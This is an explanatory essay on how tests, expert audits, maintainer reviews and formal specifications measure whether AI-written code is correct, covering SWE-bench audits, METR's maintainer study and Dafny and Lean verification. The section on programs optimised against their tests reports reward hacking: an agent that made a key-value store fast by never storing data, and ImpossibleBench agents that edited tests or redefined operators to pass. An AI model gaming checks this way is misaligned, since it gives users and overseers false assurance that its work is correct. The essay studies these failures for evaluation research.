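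They then looked for mistakes that the developers' tests would miss. For each patch, the language model GPT-4o mini compared the agent's version with the developers' and tried to write tests that one would pass and the other fail. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Under one setting, SymPy failed to create a point and gave an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent's patch switched off the check under that setting, which removed the false error but also let through points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The developers had corrected the check instead.

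One of the undecided patches was for Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Somebody had reported that saving a figure caused an error, because Python couldn't save the figure's canvas, the object that handles drawing it on the screen. With the agent's patch, the figure saves properly but has no canvas after reloading, whereas the developers' patch keeps the canvas available. The bug report covers only saving, so Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone needs the canvas afterwards. More tests would confirm that the two patches differ, but a maintainer could settle the matter by saying whether the canvas is needed.

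Wang and colleagues estimated from their sample that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which lowers the agents' success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. They counted only patches they were sure were wrong. If every undecided patch is also wrong, the same calculation gives about 31%. Most of the difference between the two figures is due to information missing from the reports.

### Stronger tests in 2026

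Agents have since improved a great deal, and researchers have tested their patches more rigorously. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write new tests in two stages. It first targeted lines near the developers' fix that the existing tests never ran. It then created plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, and wrote new tests to reject them.

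The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. As with EvalPlus, running more of the code did little by itself. GPT-5's first new tests, written before either stage, rejected at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Targeting lines that hadn't run raised this to 198 tasks, and adding the tests based on wrong patches raised it to 251. Yu and colleagues also tested patches for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and scores fell by about as much. Harder tasks therefore don't necessarily come with better tests.

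To reduce false rejections, Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to loosen tests that failed patches equivalent to the developers' own, then inspected all 500 tasks by hand. They found that the new tests for 53 tasks still required details of the developers' patch, and corrected those tests before calculating the results. They also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand, and attributed 47 of the rejections to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

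Some of the remaining rejections are open to argument. One task was to change how Django, a library for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't, so they fail if the password was entered as a number, such as 123456. The original tests used only the password "secret". Yu and colleagues count the 25 patches as wrong, and a site owner with a numeric password would probably agree. But the request as they summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords, and another maintainer might say that a password should always be text.

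*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django that is easier to judge. The developers' tests check `escape()`, which makes text safe to display on a web page. They never run `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links and depends on the format that `escape()` produces. A patch that changes `escape()` can therefore break `urlize()` and still pass the tests.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 passed SWE-bench Verified's tests on 85.0% of the tasks. For each passing patch, an AI auditor then tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the developers' patch would pass. Claude's patches survived this audit on only 58.2% of all tasks. The paper describes the drop of 26.8 percentage points as 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is nearly 32% of them.

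| Study | Programs that had passed | Basis for rejecting a program | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4's HumanEval solutions | Different output from a corrected reference solution | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues, first test | Patches from three agents | Failing the project's own tests | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues, second test | The same patches | Any difference found from the developers' patch | 30% |
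| Yu and colleagues | Patches from 30 agents | Failing GPT-5's tests, some corrected by hand | 20% |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8's patches | Any difference found from the developers' patch | 32% |

The two highest figures come from rejecting patches for any difference. Wang and colleagues did this only to find suspicious patches, and they confirmed errors in fewer than a third of those they examined. Ma and colleagues treat each difference as evidence that the patch is wrong, without separating errors from equally good readings of the report. The share of Claude's patches that are definitely wrong is probably well below 32%, though nobody has checked them as Wang and colleagues checked theirs.

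### When a program is optimised against its tests

In these experiments, the agents couldn't see the tests that graded them. In practice, agents often can, and may revise a program hundreds of times until it passes. Suppose one wrong program in a thousand would pass a set of tests. An agent that writes up to 3,000 unrelated wrong programs and stops at the first one to pass has a 95% chance of getting one accepted, because 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95. An agent that learns from each failure will probably need far fewer attempts.

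The problem gets worse if the agent also has to make the program faster, because leaving out necessary work usually saves time. This explains what happened with the key-value store that Krentsel and colleagues describe, which became six times faster when an agent stopped it from storing data. A toy version needs only a few lines:

```python
def put(key, value):
    pass

def get(key):
    return f"value-{key}"
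```

The function `put` should save a value, but it does nothing. If the benchmark always saves "value-7" under the key 7, "value-8" under 8 and so on, `get` can compute the right value from the key alone. Every test passes, and the store is very fast because it never saves anything.

Nobody had written down the requirement that the store keep its clients' values, and the test values followed a pattern. Adding only the requirement would have given a careful reviewer grounds to reject the program, but the program would still have passed the tests. Random test values would have exposed this shortcut, but the agent might then have found another that neither the requirements nor the tests ruled out, such as keeping values only until the next restart.

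Krentsel and colleagues call a case like this reward hacking, a term they reserve for false acceptances in which the wrong behaviour improved the program's score and so helped it to be selected. A program with a rare timing fault that the tests happen to miss is an ordinary false acceptance. If an agent removes the locks that prevent such faults because the program runs faster without them, and the tests don't include the conditions that would expose the faults, that is reward hacking. Adding tests helps less against reward hacking than against ordinary mistakes, since the agent can optimise against the new tests too.

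The failures that Yu and colleagues counted don't measure how often models exploit tests, because an agent that can't see the tests mostly fails through honest mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures exploitation separately. It uses tasks from existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, with the tests changed to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might be to keep one copy of each number, while the test expects [1, 3, 4] for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so Zhong and colleagues call an agent's pass rate on these tasks its cheating rate.

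Some agents edited the tests, while others used more elaborate methods, such as redefining the operators that the tests relied on. The cheating rate depended on the wording of the prompt, whether the agent had access to the tests, and the feedback it received.

The word "cheating" implies that the written instructions take precedence over the tests. In ordinary work, a developer who finds that they conflict may reasonably conclude that the instructions are out of date and the tests show what people want. An agent that writes a normal program to fit the tests could be making the same judgement. An agent that edits the tests or redefines an operator can't be defended this way, because the resulting program satisfies neither the instructions nor the original tests.

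### Tests written by the AI that wrote the code

Agents often write their own tests, and they can build the same misreading into both the program and the tests. An agent that takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number will write `keep_one` and a test that expects [1, 2, 3, 4]. The test passes even if the user wanted every repeated number removed, leaving [1, 3, 4].

If the requirements are complete, better testing techniques might be enough. In September 2026, Dan Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* tested this by comparing 30 sets of instructions for agents implementing Zstd, a data compression format, in the programming language Rust. In an earlier post about the task, Luu explains that the agents received the format's public specification and a list of corrections to it, had no internet access, and never saw the tests that would grade them.

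All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One group received no advice about testing. For most of the others, Luu's prompt named a technique or tool to use, such as fuzzing, property-based testing (which checks general rules on generated inputs) or the Lean prover. Four groups could consult a "skill", a file of more detailed guidance. Luu ran each set of instructions 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at very high effort, for a total of 4,800 runs. He recorded how many programs passed every hidden test.

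No technique did much better than the rest, and agents given no advice scored well above average. Test-driven development, which means writing each test before the code it checks, did worse than average, even though agents using it wrote twice as many tests. A short skill written by Luu scored highest, but the agents largely ignored one of its main recommendations, which was to check risky parts again from scratch without looking at the code. The instruction "make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no advice, which Luu attributes to chance.

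The agents mostly used the techniques superficially:

- With fuzzing, they mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid before reaching any difficult code. Only 10 of the 160 agents generated random inputs with the right structure, and half of those found real bugs.
- With differential testing, none wrote two complete versions of the program. When they did write part of it twice, they tended to put the same bug in both.
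- With formal tools, they mostly proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs, and some of the proofs were vacuous.
- When asked to audit their code, 151 of the 160 said that they had found a problem and changed something, but many repeated the mistake they had already made.

The differential testing result contrasts with the experiments on C compilers, in which Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Different teams wrote those compilers over many years, while here one model wrote both versions in a single session.

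Luu warns against reading much into the exact order of the techniques, since the results vary a lot by chance. The experiment also used a single model, and Zstd is an unusual program. Luu tried the same instructions on IMAP, a standard for reading email, with 40 runs each, and got similar results. Both experiments show that naming a technique to an agent wasn't enough to make the agent use it well, but they don't show that the techniques are useless.

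### Missing tests and wrong expected outputs

Some of the tests that Luu's agents wrote had the right expected output but an input that was too easy to expose mistakes. Zstd can split data into four streams, and agents often tested this feature with four identical streams, so the test would pass even if the program mixed them up. Zstd also requires certain bits to be in reverse order. One agent recognised this as a risk, worked out the correct order again and audited its code, but still got the order wrong. Its test couldn't detect the mistake because it used a palindrome, which is the same in both directions.

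In other tests the expected output itself was wrong. A calculation in Zstd shows why this is harder to repair. The correct formula is

byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00

where `<< 8` multiplies a number by 256 and 0x7F00 is another way of writing 32,512. Many agents wrote `|` in place of the second plus sign. That operator combines two numbers bit by bit without carrying, so it sometimes gives the same result as addition and sometimes doesn't. If both bytes are 0, both formulas give 32,512. If the second byte is 1, the correct answer is 32,768, but the faulty formula still gives 32,512. The formulas agree only when the second byte is 0 or 128.

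A tester who has tried only 0 can expose the mistake by adding a test with a second byte of 1 and an expected output of 32,768. But if an agent calculated the expected outputs with the faulty formula, its program would pass tests of all 65,536 pairs of bytes, while a correct program would fail 65,024 of them. The date checker in HumanEval would have caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

The programmer Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, thinks that tests with fixed expected outputs encourage people as well as machines to make this mistake. A programmer can easily run the code, copy its output and decide that the answer looks right. Someone who writes code to check the outputs for generated inputs at least has to think about what a right answer is.

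An agent can correct the formula by reading Zstd's specification again, but the words "remove duplicates" have no such document behind them.

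## Expert audits of tests and of the code that passes them

Extra tests can expose incorrect programs that earlier tests accepted. They can't show that a test rejects correct programs, because someone must first recognise that a failed program was correct. They also can't show whether a project's maintainers would want to keep a program that passes. Researchers have therefore asked experienced programmers to examine both the tests and the code.

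### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI chose the tasks for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three developers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded the task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

One of the original tasks came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that the library ignored a setting called `copy`, and asked whether they were missing something. After discussion, the maintainers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on. An agent would fail this test if it made the setting work or retired it with a differently worded warning.

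Many unfair tasks survived the selection. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected programs that worked.
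- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3, one of its models, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks whose tests reject correct programs are especially likely to end up in such a group. If the other 362 tasks are all fair, the share for the whole benchmark is 16.4%. The selection would also have left out most tasks whose tests are too weak, because weak tests are easy to pass.

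One faulty task concerns pyreverse, a part of the Python tool Pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type annotations. For a value `a` annotated as `str`, Python's text type, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. The developers' fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, and their test file begins by importing it. If an agent gives its own function a different name, Python can't load the test file, and the patch fails before any diagram is tested. Whether the diagram should show `str` or `String` depends on what the user wants, but the function's name doesn't matter to someone who only uses pyreverse.

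In the other example, the SymPy function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and a leave remainder 0. SymPy's developers fixed this together with two other reported problems, and extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. Their tests cover all three reports, but the benchmark's description covers only the missing 0. Models often fixed that correctly but failed the tests for the rest.

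The Pylint test rejects programs that do everything anyone wanted. But SymPy's maintainers wanted all three changes, so a patch that makes only the one the agent was asked to make is incomplete.

A model can also pass an unfair test by remembering what the developers did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests for a change to Django require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, report that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 94.4% of 500 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified. Unless they changed the tests, the model must have passed at least 54 of the 82 faulty tasks, because it failed only 28 tasks in total. A high score may therefore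 partly reflect knowledge of what maintainers once decided, which would not help with a new request.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro too.

An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the tests and read each project's code investigated every task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 faulty tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the automatic analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%. The faults were of four main kinds:

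| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The tests require details that the description doesn't give | False rejection |
| The description leaves out requirements that the tests check, and an agent couldn't reasonably infer them | False rejection |
| The tests check too little of what the description asks for | False acceptance |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |

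The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both figures may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and stopped recommending it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits and the hidden requirements its tests assume.

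### Why a test for one change makes a poor specification

The developers who wrote these tests had done nothing wrong. A developer who adds a test to a fix needs it to fail on the old code, pass on the new code and fail again if somebody later undoes the fix. A test that calls `get_annotation` by name does all of this. Everyone who works on the project can see the function, and there is no other version of the fix for the test to reject.

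A benchmark runs the same test on programs written by someone who has never seen the fix. The developers needed a test that separates one program from its predecessor, but the benchmark's test must accept every program in U, in the notation of Councilman and colleagues, and reject all others. Maintainers and contributors also settle many details in conversation, as they did with the warning in scikit-learn, and the original report contains none of these details.

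The developers' own fix is not always a good standard either. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers often found unhandled cases in the merged changes, and an AI agent found a security hole in one of them.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes several precautions against unfair tests. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Each developer had to write a valid solution unlike the reference and check that it passed, then try to get a deliberately wrong one accepted. For complicated tasks, an AI model adjusts the tests to each solution's function names and error messages. This would have solved the problem with `get_annotation`, but someone still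 has to decide which differences are superficial. A difference in a function's name usually is, unless other people's programs call that function.

### What maintainers would merge

Even fair tests leave out things that maintainers care about. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would reject patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers, two from the scikit-learn project and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

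The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models' test scores exceeded their acceptance rates by an average of 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

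The baseline is uncertain because the sample has only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, still large at either end.

For each rejected patch, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- The patch didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
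- Its code was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

The reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality, so the acceptance rate barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5's code was clearly lower in quality than code from Anthropic's models.

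METR does not conclude that AI agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The gap also ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it isn't clear whether the project or the reviewer was stricter. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and the gap may be quite different for models from late 2026.

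METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. To check this assumption, it showed the maintainers 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests there should be more such tasks, because 82 faulty tasks would make up a large part of those that models fail. But METR's sample was small and not random, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also have real faults.

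In an earlier experiment with a similar result, METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of tasks from real projects. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review by METR's own staff.

### Newer models and maintainers' standards

FrontierCode provides more recent evidence, although no maintainer reviews the patches. The maintainers who write the tasks decide in advance what would make them refuse a patch, and tests and an AI model apply those criteria. A patch that fails any criterion scores zero. In October 2026, Cognition reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores can't be compared directly with METR's, because Cognition chose difficult tasks and kept the instructions short. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

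Some of the criteria cover requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, if a report describes a bug in one place and similar code elsewhere has the same bug, the agent must fix both. But Lu and colleagues also want patches to change no more than necessary. A maintainer might welcome the second fix or ask for it in a separate patch, and the agent can't always tell from the code which the maintainer would prefer.

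A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a patch works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by AI agents that were supposed to make programs faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. The maintainers presumably wanted faster programs in all 30 cases, so measurement was a better guide to whether they got what they wanted than their decision to merge.

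Maintainers also consider who wrote the code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), programmers rated how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automatic checks. For changes meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents gave a lower rating if an AI model had written the change, and 21 gave a higher one. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written contributions and found that maintainers had closed most of them without comment. Some maintainers who gave a reason opposed AI-written code in general. METR's decision to hide who wrote the code was therefore important, because a rejection can otherwise reflect a maintainer's opinion of AI rather than of the program.

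### Is it a fault or a matter of style?

METR's reasons for rejection seem to separate incorrect programs from correct ones that are badly written. In practice, the distinction is hard to apply.

One FrontierCode task asks for a new C++ function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings, and for the whole program to use it. Many maintainers would write a two-line warning like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
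              << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function only for the first line:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. Claude's version still fails the task's criteria. If somebody later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only half of the warning will go there. Lu and colleagues treat this as a code quality problem, but a maintainer could just as well call the patch unfinished, because the task was to send every warning through one function and Claude's version bypasses that function for half of this one.

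A style rule can also affect what a program accepts. Django's guidelines tell contributors to write `assertIs(x, True)` in tests instead of `assertTrue(x)`. Because `assertTrue` accepts anything that Python treats as true, including the number 1 or a non-empty list, the rule makes tests stricter. Dang and colleagues show a patch that breaks the rule by writing `assertTrue(all(...))`. Python's `all` returns only `True` or `False`, so the two forms accept the same results here. Anyone who knows Python can establish that without asking Django's maintainers, but only the maintainers can say whether they would still want the line changed.

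A project's written rules are part of its stated requirements, and a program can check many of them. Dang and colleagues turned the guidelines of 12 projects into 823 automatic checks. AI agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work, even though they were told where to find the guidelines. Putting all the rules into one file raised compliance by less than nine percentage points on average, so missing information was only part of the problem. Rules also differ between projects. Django requires the message accompanying a change to include the number of the reported issue, while Flask, another library for building websites, forbids including it.

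Some rejections clearly concern correctness, because a reviewer can point to an input for which the program does something the request rules out. Others clearly concern taste, such as a preference for shorter lines. Many cases in between depend on what will happen to the code later. A tester can run two programs to find out whether they behave differently today, but whether they will still behave alike after the next change depends on the maintainers' plans, which are often in neither the code nor the request.

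### Which working program people prefer

Users may have preferences between programs that give the same results. In an example from *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Vibe Checker*), a user wants a function for the nth Fibonacci number and asks for a `for` loop. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. A function that calls itself twice to find those two numbers passes the same tests as one with a loop, but it does not follow the instruction.

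Zhong and colleagues call such instructions non-functional, but this one affects how long the code takes to run. To compute the 50th number, the function that calls itself makes about 40 billion calls if it doesn't store intermediate results, while the loop runs about 50 times. Even a user who had never mentioned loops would complain about the wait.

To measure how much such instructions matter, Zhong and colleagues collected 30 that a program can check, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function. They tested 31 models for working code and for following these instructions. They then compared the results with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, using more than 800,000 votes on coding questions. Their combined score was

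α × (instructions followed) + (1 − α) × (tests passed)

where α is a number from 0 to 1. On practical programming tasks, the score matched the ratings best with α at 0.4, or at 0.7 when they compared only the order of the models. Instruction-following alone predicted that order better than test results alone. On problems from programming contests, test results were the better predictor.

A combination chosen in this way can't do worse than either measure alone, because α may be 0 or 1. The finding that a mixture works best is therefore less informative than it sounds, although Zhong and colleagues report a clear improvement. The comparison is also between models, not individual programs. Voters tend to prefer models that follow such instructions, but they may have other reasons for preferring them, and they weren't necessarily choosing between two programs that worked.

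### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers often disagree. If intent were always definite and reviewers always knew it, they would disagree only when somebody made a mistake. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged, though they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable. All 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified had previously satisfied three reviewers.

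Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases in which reviewers agree, and c is the share in which they would agree by chance. If two reviewers each accept a random half of the patches, they agree about half the time, and kappa is about 0. If they each accept half but agree on 80% of the patches, kappa is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

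Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied disagreement among engineers at Google. Three of the researchers each wrote a list of requirements for fixing five bugs that automatic tools had reported, such as the use of a variable before it had a value. They then judged 52 AI-written patches that had passed the relevant tests. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.31. When each of them judged the patches again with a colleague's list, their new verdicts matched their earlier ones with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, so changing the list altered the verdicts almost as much as changing the person. Three new reviewers who all used the same, improved lists reached a kappa of 0.66.

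One of their examples shows why even these bugs leave room for disagreement. A program read a variable that had never been set. The tool could recognise this as a fault without knowing the program's purpose, and setting the variable to any value would have stopped the tool from reporting it. But the list of requirements calls for the particular value that means "not set" in that program, and for a particular way of writing the repair in C++. A wrong value could cause errors elsewhere in the program, while the way of writing the repair is closer to style. A patch that misses either requirement counts as invalid.

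In a larger trial with shared lists, three reviewers judged 115 patches and agreed unanimously on 81. Shi and colleagues sorted the other 34 by the cause of the disagreement:

| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| A reviewer overlooked a requirement on the list | 15 |
| Reviewers differed over changes that the fix didn't need | 9 |
| The list was unclear, incomplete or contradictory | 8 |
| Reviewers differed over whether the code worked | 2 |

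The 15 oversights are mistakes and don't suggest that anyone's intent was vague. In the 17 cases of unnecessary changes and unclear lists, nobody had settled what the patch should be like, so there may have been no right verdict. Reviewers in other studies also disagree about how much a patch should change. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), agreement (kappa) on whether a patch contained unrelated changes was 0.64 for one tool's patches and 0.47 for another's. The paper attributes the lower figure to the subjectivity of the question.

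Better agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right about what people want. A shared list raises agreement partly by settling open questions, and three reviewers who follow the same mistaken list will agree. None of the reviewers in Shi and colleagues' study had written the original code.

Writing a good list of requirements is also hard to automate. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft one for each of 50 bugs, using the bug report and the developers' fix. Engineers had to correct 44 of the drafts, mostly by deleting material. They removed unnecessary demands from 31 lists and, from 10, requirements that only the developers' own fix would have met. An AI judge recognised 66% of the valid patches using the original drafts and 93% using the corrected lists.

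## Formal specifications written by AI, and how often they say what was meant

AI models can write requirements as formal specifications as well as in English, and a verifier can then prove that a program meets the specification for every permitted input. But someone who can't read code usually can't read a formal specification either, so they may not notice if it is wrong. Researchers have measured how often AI-written specifications are wrong and looked for ways to detect the errors without asking the user.

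### How a verifier works

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes conditions next to the code, and Dafny tries to prove them automatically. This method returns the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
{
  result := nums[0];
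  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant result in nums
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] <= result
  {
    if nums[i] > result { result := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions: the result is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger. From these lines, the code and the loop invariants, Dafny generates proof obligations, which are formulas that must all be true if the method is correct:

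- Every position that the method reads exists.
- The invariants hold before the loop starts.
- If the invariants hold before a round of the loop, they hold after it.
- When the loop ends, the invariants imply both postconditions.
- The loop does end, because each round brings `i` closer to the length of the list.

Dafny negates each obligation and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver shows that there are none, the obligation holds for every list.

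When `nums[i]` is larger than `result`, the loop sets `result` to `nums[i]`. The last invariant could then fail only if one of the first i + 1 numbers were larger than `nums[i]`. But `nums[i]` can't be larger than itself, and all the earlier numbers are at most the old `result`, which was smaller. The solver reaches this contradiction without trying any particular list.

A solver can also fail to prove something true, so a rejection doesn't show that a program is wrong. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes two sequences that provably have the same length and the same element at every position. Dafny didn't prove them equal until the proof included extra hints. Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, also relies on a solver. In Lean, users instead build the proof interactively, with commands called tactics (*AlgoVeri*, 2026).

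Dafny proves only what the annotations and the rules of the language require. If someone deletes both `ensures` lines and replaces the body with `result := 0`, Dafny accepts the method, because no remaining condition requires the result to be the largest number.

### Proving code against a given specification

Most tests of AI models on writing formally verified code supply the specification. *P³* (2026) compares eight collections of tasks, of which only two require the model to write the specification as well as the code and the proof.

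*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection, with 12,504 specifications. "Vericoding" means writing a program and a proof from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in plain language. Nine AI models had about five attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after every failure. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model for each language succeeded on 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

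Those rates are from 2025, and models have improved since. DafnyBench supplies 782 programs with their specifications, and the model only has to add hints such as loop invariants. The best result was 68% in June 2024, and Bursuc and colleagues reached 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Vero* (2026), agents have the harder task of implementing and proving whole multi-file projects in Lean, and the strongest agent completed 27 of 43.

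Bursuc and colleagues also tried adding plain-language descriptions to some of the specifications, which made no significant difference. This makes sense, because a formula can be proved without knowing why anybody wants it. For the same reason, a model can succeed with a faulty specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each language and source, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. They point out that these are still valid tasks, only different from the intended ones. That is reasonable for a test of proving ability, but a user with such a specification would have a proof of the wrong property.

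### Writing the specification from plain language

*Verina* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tested AI models on writing code, specifications and proofs for 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a correct specification for 52.3% and a successful proof for 4.9%.

Proof was only briefly the bottleneck. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave newer agents Verina's reference programs and specifications. After six faulty tasks were excluded, the best agent proved that the program met its specification in 159 of the remaining 183. The comparison with o3 isn't exact, because the newer agents had more attempts and better tools, but the difference is very large.

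The 52.3% figure probably overstates how well o3 would write specifications from ordinary requests. Many of the original task descriptions were short and ambiguous, so Ye and colleagues rewrote them to state the input types and the exact output required. The typical description is 110 words long. o3 was therefore given much of the detail that an ordinary request would leave out.

Sosso and colleagues mainly studied CLEVER, which turns 161 of the HumanEval problems into Lean tasks. For each problem, a model must write a specification from the description and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In CLEVER's original tests, the best systems completed all of this for one problem. Sosso and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and the best agent completed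 59 problems.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from the references. The audit found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the error was in how the condition was written in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was to write "the input is valid and the result is right" instead of "if the input is valid, the result is right". No program can meet the first condition when the input is invalid. Missing brackets caused another 12 errors. In the reference for "remove duplicates", which is also one of the 80, reading past the end of a list gives a default value, which weakens the condition.

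Another 21 references were based on a misreading of the description. In one problem, the program must swap capital and small letters, so that "Hello" becomes "hELLO". The reference requires each character of the output to have the opposite case from the matching input character, but doesn't require it to be the same letter. A program could turn "Hello" into "qWXYZ" and still meet it.

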